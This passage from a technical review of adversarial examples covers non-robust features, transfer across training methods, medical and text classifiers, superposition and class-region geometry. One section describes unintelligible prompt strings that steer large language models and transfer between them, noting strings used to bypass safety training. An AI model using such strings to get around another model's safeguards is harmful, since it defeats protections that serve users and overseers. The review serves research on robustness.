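Their score isn't adjusted for guessing, so a low score can still mean accuracy above chance. For a method that reaches 80% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a score of 0.31 would mean about 25% accuracy, compared with 10% from guessing. For a method that normally reaches 40% on Tiny ImageNet, a score of 0.13 would mean about 5%, ten times the 0.5% from guessing. The non-robust features are therefore much less useful to some other methods, but probably not useless.

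The test's design also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. In the non-robust dataset, a picture of a truck may be labeled "horse" because of a faint pattern. Supervised learning uses the label throughout training, which pushes the network to pick up the pattern. A contrastive network is trained only to tell pictures apart, and it can do that using the truck alone. If it never represents the faint pattern, the linear classifier cannot recover it later. A low score may therefore mean that contrastive training failed to capture the pattern, even though the pattern predicts the label.

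This objection does not explain everything Li and colleagues found. They also made non-robust datasets from each self-supervised network, but started from random noise, so the images contained no visible object, such as a truck, to compete with the faint pattern. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Network that supplied the brittle patterns | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked-image learner | Diffusion learner |
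|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method learns best from its own brittle patterns, although contrastive learning does almost as well as masked-image modelling on patterns from a masked-image network. In the first row, contrastive learning reached 60.0% on patterns from a contrastive network, while supervised learning reached only 18.7%, even though it had labels throughout. Different methods evidently rely on different brittle patterns. The table also shows that contrastive and diffusion networks have plenty of useful, brittle patterns, so these are not unique to supervised learning.

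### Robustness and attacks across methods

Li and colleagues similarly tested robustness by training classifiers with all four methods on robust versions of CIFAR-10 and attacking them with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The least robust method kept 0.23% accuracy when a supervised network had filtered the data and 1.16% when a contrastive network had. They concluded that robust features lose their robustness under other training methods.

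But supervised learning itself had little robustness on these datasets, keeping only 3.5% on the first and 2.2% on the second, so these results give little information about differences between training methods. (The 12% measured at the same budget in another experiment came from a dataset made with an ℓ2-robust filter.)

Their transfer results are clearer evidence of such differences. Adversarial examples transferred easily between three supervised architectures but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network, even when both were ResNets. Further tests showed that the separation is partial, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that the distinction between methods is "not absolute". In one test, an attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's representation of an image away from its original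 value, lowered accuracy to 33.2% without using any labels. An attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

Self-supervised networks do not appear to be much harder to attack than supervised ones, which suggests that brittle features are not only a by-product of training on labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised networks with a supervised one on ImageNet. All eight were ResNet-50s, and the self-supervised ones used labels only in training the final classification layer. Averaged over a range of attacks, the supervised network lost 55% of its clean accuracy, and the self-supervised ones lost between 46% and 57%. Because the attacks varied in strength, these figures are better for comparing models than for judging how robust any of them is. Details of the training method made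 a difference, as successive versions of one contrastive method, MoCo, lost 71%, 52% and 46%. On finding people in photographs and on outlining objects, all the models were about equally vulnerable.

### What is left of the 2019 claim?

Ilyas and colleagues claim that robust and non-robust features both "constitute useful signals for standard classification". Li and colleagues also find that supervised networks can classify photographs using non-robust features, but they propose a stricter standard, on which a feature counts as real only if many learning methods can use it. A pattern can fail that standard and still predict the label on photographs that no network was trained on.

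By the stricter standard, photographs are better described as containing many brittle, predictive patterns, with the training method and architecture influencing which of them a network uses. This undermines a broader reading of the 2019 paper, in which a dataset contains one fixed set of non-robust features that any network trained on it will learn. Ilyas and colleagues encouraged that reading when they wrote that vulnerability is "not inherently tied to the standard training framework". The influence of training and architecture is also why adversarial examples can transfer well between supervised networks and poorly to others.

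Li and colleagues therefore narrow the claim without refuting it. They tested only patterns added to the images using other networks, so it remains open whether the naturally occurring fine detail that Yin and colleagues isolated would help self-supervised networks.

### Medical images

Most of this evidence comes from photographs of everyday objects. In April 2026, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary scans with wrong diagnoses. They used five datasets from the MedMNIST collection: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). The images were 32 by 32 pixels and the ℓ∞ budget was 4/255.

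On all five datasets, a network trained on the relabelled images did well above chance on ordinary test images. It reached 59.2% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The study averages accuracy over the classes so that common diagnoses do not dominate. Mouton and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random and did not add a version that shifts every label by a fixed amount, so leaked robust features may explain some of the accuracy.

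They also trained networks adversarially, to see how well a model does when it relies mainly on robust features, and tested every network on corrupted images with blur, noise, changed contrast or heavy compression. The results for two of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Standard training: clean | Standard training: corrupted | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
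| PathMNIST | 88.6% | 24.9% | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST | 82.9% | 27.7% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across the five datasets, discouraging brittle features lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on most of the datasets, though the chest X-rays were an exception. Networks trained only on brittle features usually fell to just above chance on corrupted images. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the others kept essentially none. The corruption results fit Hendrycks and Gilmer's view that the same reliance on superficial patterns causes both kinds of failure. *Natural Jammers* describes cases where such patterns cause errors even on unmodified images.

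Doubling the budget to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern. Mouton and colleagues noted that they had tested only artificial corruptions and had not trained any network to withstand them, though such training might have narrowed the gap. The study shows that brittle, useful patterns occur in many kinds of image, but because all its networks were supervised and convolutional, it does not address the objection that these patterns arise from only one kind of training.

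### Text classifiers

An attacker cannot change a sentence invisibly, so the formal definition of a non-robust feature does not carry over directly to text. But researchers can still ask whether the words that fool a model predict a label in its training data.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) examined short sequences of words that cause errors when added to almost any input. One test used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. An automated search found words that closely matched those that occur unusually often with one label in SNLI. Conversely, adding the single word "no", which is typical of contradictions, cut one model's accuracy to 2.26% on pairs whose second sentence follows from the first.

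Links between words and labels are easier to attribute to the data than non-robust features in images, because researchers can find them by counting words, without consulting a model. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) did this for a system that flags unfair clauses in online terms of service. Words chosen only by their statistical association with labels in the training data worked as attacks, though less well than words found with access to the system. Changing these associations also changes the vulnerability. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024), further training on data in which the attack words occurred equally often with every label made a model more accurate and more resistant to those words.

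These words resemble type C features, since they reflect how people wrote the dataset more than what the sentences mean. If so, a text classifier might be able to stop using them with little loss of accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, limited how much information about the input a model could carry forward, aiming to keep robust features and filter out the rest. Robust accuracy rose significantly on three standard text datasets, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The medical networks showed a clearer trade-off between accuracy and robustness, though the two studies used different methods and data.

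### Strings that only language models can read

*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) showed that many ordinary prompts have a counterpart that is unintelligible to people but produces similar behaviour in a large language model, and that these counterparts often work on other models too. They seem to be a textual version of the noise-like patterns in images.

Much of an unreadable prompt's effect seems to come from readable pieces, similar to how type B features in images are pieces of recognisable objects. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) took 208 unintelligible prompts, each of which made the model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation, and deleted or replaced their tokens (words or fragments of words) one at a time. In 73% of the prompts, some tokens could be deleted without changing the continuation. Other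 tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. The rest were keywords loosely connected to the output, and the last token usually led naturally into it. The tokens that the four researchers marked as important were harder to replace, though the researchers had seen the output before marking them, which made the task easier.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested more directly whether such strings carry meaning. They converted short passages into garbled strings from which two small language models could recover the original, then asked other models ordinary questions about the passages. Some passages described invented things, so the models could not answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems. As a control, they shuffled the words of the original passages and inserted stray characters. The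 table gives the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o, that were not used to make the strings.

| Passage | Original text | Garbled string | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 80% | 54% |
| Arithmetic problems | 88% | 54% | 27% |

The garbled strings therefore convey much that shuffled words do not, even to models with different designs. In a second experiment, which resembles training on relabelled images, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers in which only the instructions were garbled. In head-to-head comparisons with models trained on the readable instructions, a GPT-4o judge preferred these models' answers about half the time. Part of this success has little to do with the strings, since Llama-3-8B scored 51.6% on a separate set of benchmarks even when trained with the instructions left blank, compared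 with 54.7% for garbled instructions and 55.7% for readable ones. The larger Llama-3-70B gives better evidence that the strings matter, as it scored 63.1% with blank instructions, 74.8% with garbled ones and 76.0% with readable ones.

The garbled strings contain many of the original words, and when Duan and colleagues excluded those words, the results became much worse. Their analysis suggests that the models pick out the relevant words, ignore the rest and use the question to work out how the words fit together. If so, the models are relying largely on words that people understand, rather than on a pattern that people would find meaningless. The strings were also made to preserve a passage's meaning, so they do not show whether the strings that attackers use to bypass a model's safety training work the same way.

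Transfer between language models is weaker evidence about the data than it may seem, for the reason Li and colleagues gave about images. Nearly all these models were trained to predict the next token in large, overlapping collections of text. A string that works on many of them may exploit either a regularity of written language or a tendency that this training method produces in every model.

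## What inside a network lets a small perturbation do so much?

Standard networks rely on brittle patterns, and which patterns they use depends on the data, the architecture and the training method. This doesn't explain how changing each pixel by a few levels can change the label. Two newer explanations try to do so, one based on how a network packs its features into a layer and the other on the shape of the set of images it assigns to a class. Some of the researchers behind them think they may have found the main cause of adversarial examples, which raises the question of whether their results replace the feature account or complete it.

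### Three features in two dimensions

A layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, the layer's activations. Researchers who study networks' internals often assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. Under this assumption, the activations for an image are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. A feature in this sense is part of one network's internal representation and may be robust or non-robust.

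When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, which is called superposition. For example, a layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Superposition usually works because most features are absent from most images, so they rarely interfere with each other.

Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. The network reads feature j by measuring how far the activations h extend along vⱼ:

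$$v_j^{\top}h \;=\; a_j \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from every other feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with three classes in two dimensions:

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=(0,1),\qquad v_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$$

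Features 1 and 2 do not overlap. Feature 3 has an overlap of 0.71 with feature 1 and −0.71 with feature 2, so increasing feature 3 raises the readout of feature 1 and lowers that of feature 2.

Suppose the correct class is the strongest feature, and the network picks the class with the highest readout. An attacker can then exploit the overlaps with a perturbation of total size 0.11:

| Feature | Strength before | Readout before | Strength after | Readout after |
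|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.455 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.545 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.078 | 0.014 |

Feature 2 is still the strongest, but the network now picks class 1. If the three directions were at right angles, each readout would equal the strength of its feature, and the network would pick class 1 only when class 1 was correct.

The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. If v₃ were (1, 1)/√2, the network would still have three features in two dimensions, but v₃ would overlap equally with features 1 and 2, so raising feature 3 would not help an attacker turn class 2 into class 1.

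### The best attack on a linear network

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack for a network with two linear steps. The first step stores the input x in a narrow layer, h = Wₑx, and the second computes a score for each class c, z_c = w_cᵀh. An attacker who wants to turn class j into class k has to raise z_k − z_j. A perturbation δ changes this difference by

$$(w_k-w_j)^{\top}W_e\,\delta$$

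By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of this kind is largest, for a given length of δ, when the two vectors point the same way. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta^{*}=\varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)}{\|W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)\|_2}$$

The change to input i is proportional to vᵢᵀ(w_k − w_j), where vᵢ is the direction in which the layer stores that input. So the attacker also changes inputs that belong to neither class if their directions overlap with w_k − w_j. In the example above, the attacker changes feature 3 the most.

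They trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence in the input, then compared PGD's perturbations with those given by the formula. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0.

This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient is close to the formula whether or not the features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues also caution in their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of vulnerability. Square Attack is a more independent test because it uses no gradients, and its similarity to the formula was 0.55 with 90 classes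 in 30 dimensions.

Better evidence comes from varying the amount of superposition. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Only perturbations that left the correct class unchanged counted. Robust accuracy then fell as Stevinson and colleagues added classes without widening the layer:

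| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

(With one class per dimension, the figures are below 100% presumably because of ordinary mistakes and perturbations that changed the correct class.) In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

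### Why the same attack works on two networks

Earlier experiments suggested that attacks transfer because networks share features. Stevinson and colleagues add that networks may arrange those features in the same way. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves the overlaps between them unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attack.

To test this, they varied how inputs occurred together in the training data. In one version the inputs were independent, in another they came in pairs, and in a third they followed a circular order, so that neighbouring classes were often active together. Networks tend to place features that often occur together where they interfere least, so stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements.

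With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% with paired inputs and to 98% with the circular order, where the arrangements were nearly identical. The networks had the same task and design throughout, so correlations in the data can be enough to produce transfer.

### Tests on image classifiers

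Nobody has a full list of the internal features of a trained image classifier, but the last layer contains one known direction for each class. Stevinson and colleagues therefore inserted a narrow layer, whose width they varied, just before the last layer. Most of the classifiers were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them.

For each successful attack, they compared two lists. The first, calculated only from the last layer's weights, gives how much each class's direction overlaps with the difference between the target and original classes' directions. The second gives, to a first approximation, how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score. They left out the original and target classes because the lists would automatically agree on those. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the score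 for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

The table gives the correlation between the two lists at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
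| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A similar trend appeared in networks without a narrow layer. In a CIFAR-10 network, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations show which scores an attack changes, but they don't explain why a tiny change to the pixels moves the activations so far. With ten classes in two dimensions, moving the activations from one class towards another has to shift the remaining scores in roughly the predicted pattern, regardless of why the pixels were easy to exploit.

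Removing most of the overlap between class directions in the last layer did little to protect the same kind of network, which suggests another source of vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, widening that layer from 2 dimensions to 10 reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, in step with clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a result of limited capacity. The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure, or from something else.

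Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a "sufficient (though not necessary)" condition for vulnerability. The constructed problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows why it isn't necessary. Their classifier only adds up its weak features and never has to recover them separately, yet it is still vulnerable.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first proposed a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. It studied small networks that compress many features into a narrow layer and are trained to reconstruct them. In these networks, vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed. If superposition causes vulnerability, making a network robust might reduce its superposition.

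Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments with 100 features and a layer of 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, since rarer features are easier to pack together. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. It dipped when the network stored features in opposite-pointing pairs, in which raising one feature can only lower the readout of the other.

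Gorton and Lewis then trained the same networks adversarially, which reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others.

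To study real image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Because they could not measure superposition directly, they trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a long learned list. With the number of directions held fixed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues object that other differences between the networks could explain this result. For example, a robust network might use fewer features per image without storing them any further apart.

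PGD also increased the number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if it worked by activating many overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness, so they cannot say how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes has the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders but counted effective features:

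$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of the total activation that goes to direction i. F is 50 if 50 directions share the activation equally, and smaller if a few of them dominate. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

On two-class tasks, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features. On ten-class tasks it cut that number by up to 60%, though wide enough networks still gained features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in deep layers rose up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features to a network with spare capacity and forces a network without it to drop some.

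The two ResNet-18 results may be compatible, since ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and leaves a network of the same design with less spare capacity. Even so, a network can become more robust while storing more features per neuron, so the amount of superposition does not determine robustness. The arrangement of features might still matter. According to *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), it is still unknown whether forcing features closer to right angles with one another would make a network less vulnerable.

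### Does superposition replace non-robust features?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposed a link between the two accounts, in which adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, so that it has fewer features to store.

To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 features labelled robust and 70 labelled non-robust. The robust features had values up to 6, and the non-robust ones up to 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. At two of those levels, networks with standard training dropped none.

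The clean result depends heavily on the experiment's design. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average length of the input. This is about 1 or more, at least five times the largest value a non-robust feature could take. The networks also reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them, so no feature was useful for predicting a label. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the distinction made by Ilyas and colleagues. The four sparsity levels also came from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features. The experiment shows that the proposed causal chain can occur, but the chain is still untested in an image classifier.

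Gorton and Lewis also suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial examples because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of patterns that are useful for classification. This explanation still depends on useful patterns in the data, because a new network learns nothing about the true classes from another network's bugs.

Superposition complements the feature account, which uses useful patterns to explain what an attacker can change in the image and why a second network can learn from the change. Interference between features helps explain how changes to many unrelated features can add up to a wrong answer, and why a feature may be robust in one network but brittle in another. It could also produce some adversarial bugs when networks arrange their features differently. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link overlapping features to vulnerability,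 but that nobody has shown how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

### How large is the set of images a network calls a cat?

The geometric explanation starts from all possible images, most of which look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues studied the class region, the set of images that a network assigns to a particular class with more than 90% confidence. They call it the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they repeated the following procedure up to a million times per class.

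1. Start from random noise, with every colour value drawn independently between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image in the direction that increases the logarithm of the class's probability.
3. Set any value that has left the valid range back to the nearest valid one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probability exceeds 0.9, then store the image.

Unlike PGD, this search has no perturbation budget. Salvatore and colleagues then estimated the dimension of the sampled set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along independent directions:

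$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If three directions have variances of 1, 1 and 0.1, the ratio is about 2.2. If all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image had equal variance, the ratio would be 3,072.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate instead compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set with many dimensions, these distances are almost equal. For a d-dimensional set, the ratio of the second distance to the first is at most μ with probability 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, so the observed ratios give an estimate of d. With too few samples, the method underestimates high dimensions.

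The class regions of a standard CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the class regions of a standard ResNet-50 had participation ratios above 130,000, out of a maximum of 150,528.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gave a similar result. The set of images matching the caption "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, as did the set matching a string of random letters. The phenomenon is therefore not limited to networks trained on fixed class labels.

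### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every image lies close to every class. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the class region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image x to the surface of the ellipsoid 𝓔 is roughly

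$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{E})^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2$$

where R is a typical radius. The first term comes from the dimensions that the ellipsoid lacks. In each of these, the image and the ellipsoid's centre are two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. The second term is the distance left to cover in the ellipsoid's own dimensions, and it is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough.

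For CIFAR-10-sized images, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. The squared distance between two random images is about 512. The model reproduces the trend but not the scale of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74.

They then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to above 70%. More robust networks generally had class regions of lower dimension, and the participation ratio of the most robust was about 250. Their regions also lay further from random noise. The average squared distance was near zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for those with the lowest. Starting from real photographs gave slightly shorter distances but much the same pattern,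 and tests on ImageNet networks gave consistent results.

### Does high dimension cause vulnerability?

The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, and their designers were aiming for robustness, not low dimension. Adversarial training might both shrink the class regions and protect the network without the shrinking causing the protection. Dimension does affect distance in the ellipsoid model, but that effect depends on the ellipsoid shape, which real class regions may not have.

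The sampling method also ties measured dimension to robustness. Every search starts from noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, its samples are still almost pure noise, so their participation ratio must be near 3,060. The standard network's samples do have the flat frequency spectrum of noise. A robust network needs larger changes, which leave more structure in the samples and lower their measured dimension. Salvatore and colleagues' predictions about dimension and distance are therefore not independent.

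Requiring 90% confidence from both networks may further lower the dimension measured for the robust one. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, whereas standard networks often give 95% or more, so the search must push a robust network much further beyond its usual confidence.

Mathematically, all these regions have the same dimension. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so any image with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small ball of images that also exceed 90%, and that ball extends in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio therefore measures how evenly the samples spread out, which depends partly on where the search started.

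A model can also be robust when its class regions are high-dimensional. One of the 18 networks has 43.2% robust accuracy, yet the participation ratios of its class regions range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The robust rule in Tsipras and colleagues' problem is a more extreme case. It uses one strong feature and none of the other 10,000 numbers, so its class regions extend in every direction, but no perturbation within the budget changes the sign of the strong feature.

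Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features cannot be the only cause of vulnerability, because robust networks shrink the whole region of images assigned to a class rather than just ignoring particular features. But ignoring brittle features could itself shrink that region. When a network responds to thousands of faint patterns, a search starting from almost any image can reach high confidence by slightly changing many of those patterns. Once the network ignores them, the search has to build larger structures into the image, and the resulting samples look less like noise. On this reading, the class regions are large because the network relies on brittle features, and their geometry describes the same vulnerability across the whole space of images.

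An experiment could separate these possibilities by training networks to have smaller class regions, without using adversarial examples, and then measuring their robust accuracy with AutoAttack. If robust accuracy rose while the networks still relied on the same brittle features, dimension would have an effect of its own.

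## How does adversarial training build human knowledge into a model?

Adversarial training changes the training objective, which determines which patterns help a network lower its loss. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this change supplies human knowledge about which differences between images should not matter, and that labelled photographs alone cannot supply it.

### The perturbation set as a prior

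In machine learning, a prior is an assumption that designers build into a model instead of leaving the model to learn it from data. Convolutional layers, for example, apply the same small filters at every position in an image because people know that a cat's position in a picture doesn't change what it is. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial training as a way to impose a prior too. Its objective differs from the standard one only in the set of perturbations it allows an attacker to make, and a person chooses that set. Allowing every colour value to change by up to 8/255 builds in the assumption that no such change should alter the label.

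Adversarial training builds in this knowledge indirectly, without specifying features such as ears or a tail. Relying on a pattern that an allowed perturbation can reverse raises the loss, so the model learns to rely more on patterns that survive. People ignore these perturbations too, and Engstrom and colleagues expect this shared invariance to push the model towards the features that people use. The objective doesn't guarantee this, since a pattern can survive small changes and still mean nothing to a person.

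Tsipras and colleagues compare adversarial training with data augmentation. Random cropping shows a model some of the changes that should not matter, while adversarial training searches for the change that most increases the model's loss. If adversarial training acts as a prior, it should help most when data are scarce. They found that it raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but that this benefit disappeared as the training set grew. They also caution that the right set of perturbations depends on the task. A difference in shade that nobody would notice in a photograph of a truck might matter in an X-ray.

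### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect of this prior exactly for a simple problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean yμ\* and covariance Σ\*, a matrix that records how much the data vary in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the values under which the training data are most probable. It then predicts the class that makes x more probable, which gives a linear rule:

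$$\hat y=\mathrm{sign}\big(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

If the directions vary independently, the weight on each one is its class mean divided by its variance. So a direction with little variance can get a large weight even if the classes differ only slightly along it.

This rule implicitly measures distance in standard deviations, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

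An ℓ2 attacker's budget limits a perturbation's Euclidean length, whereas the classifier measures length relative to how much the data vary in each direction. Where the data vary little, a perturbation that uses almost none of the budget is long by the classifier's measure. In this model, adversarial vulnerability is the mismatch between the two measures.

The first theorem puts a number on the mismatch. Suppose the attacker may perturb x freely but pays a price C for the squared length of the perturbation. For a learner that has found the true μ\* and Σ\*, the attack raises the loss, up to a constant factor, by

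$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^{2}-d$$

where σᵢ is the variance in direction i and d is the number of directions. With C = 200 and variances of 1 and 0.01, the increase is 3.01, nearly all of it from the second direction. If the same total variance is split equally, the increase is only 0.04.

### What robust training learns

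The second theorem describes a learner that fits the same model to data under attack. It still learns the true mean, but its estimate of the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

The number λ depends on the attacker's budget. With no attack, 1/λ is zero and the formula reduces to Σ\*. As the budget grows, so does 1/λ, which adds the same amount to the variance in every direction and so changes small variances proportionally more than large ones.

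The attacker raises the loss by moving each point farther from its class mean, most strongly in directions where the variance is low. The learner fits its covariance to the moved points, so it treats those directions as noisy and gives them less weight.

### A two-dimensional example

Let the class means be ±(1, 0.2) and the variances 1 and 0.01. A classifier that uses only the first direction labels 84.1% of points correctly. One that uses only the second labels 97.7% correctly, because the means are closer together in that direction but each class is much narrower. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 can move a point by 0.3 standard deviations along the first direction or by 3 along the second. Under this attack, accuracy falls to 75.8% for the first classifier and 15.9% for the second.

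Standard training gives the two directions weights of 1/1 and 0.2/0.01, or 1 and 20. For robust training, take 1/λ = 0.1. The formula then gives variances of

$$0.5+0.1+\sqrt{0.1+0.25}\approx 1.19\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.005+0.1+\sqrt{0.001+0.000025}\approx 0.137$$

The first variance rises by about a fifth, and the second rises almost fourteenfold. The weights become 1/1.19 ≈ 0.84 and 0.2/0.137 ≈ 1.46, so the brittle direction now gets only about 1.7 times the weight of the other.

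A linear rule with weights w has an accuracy under attack of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^{\top}\mu_*-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_*\,w}}\right)$$

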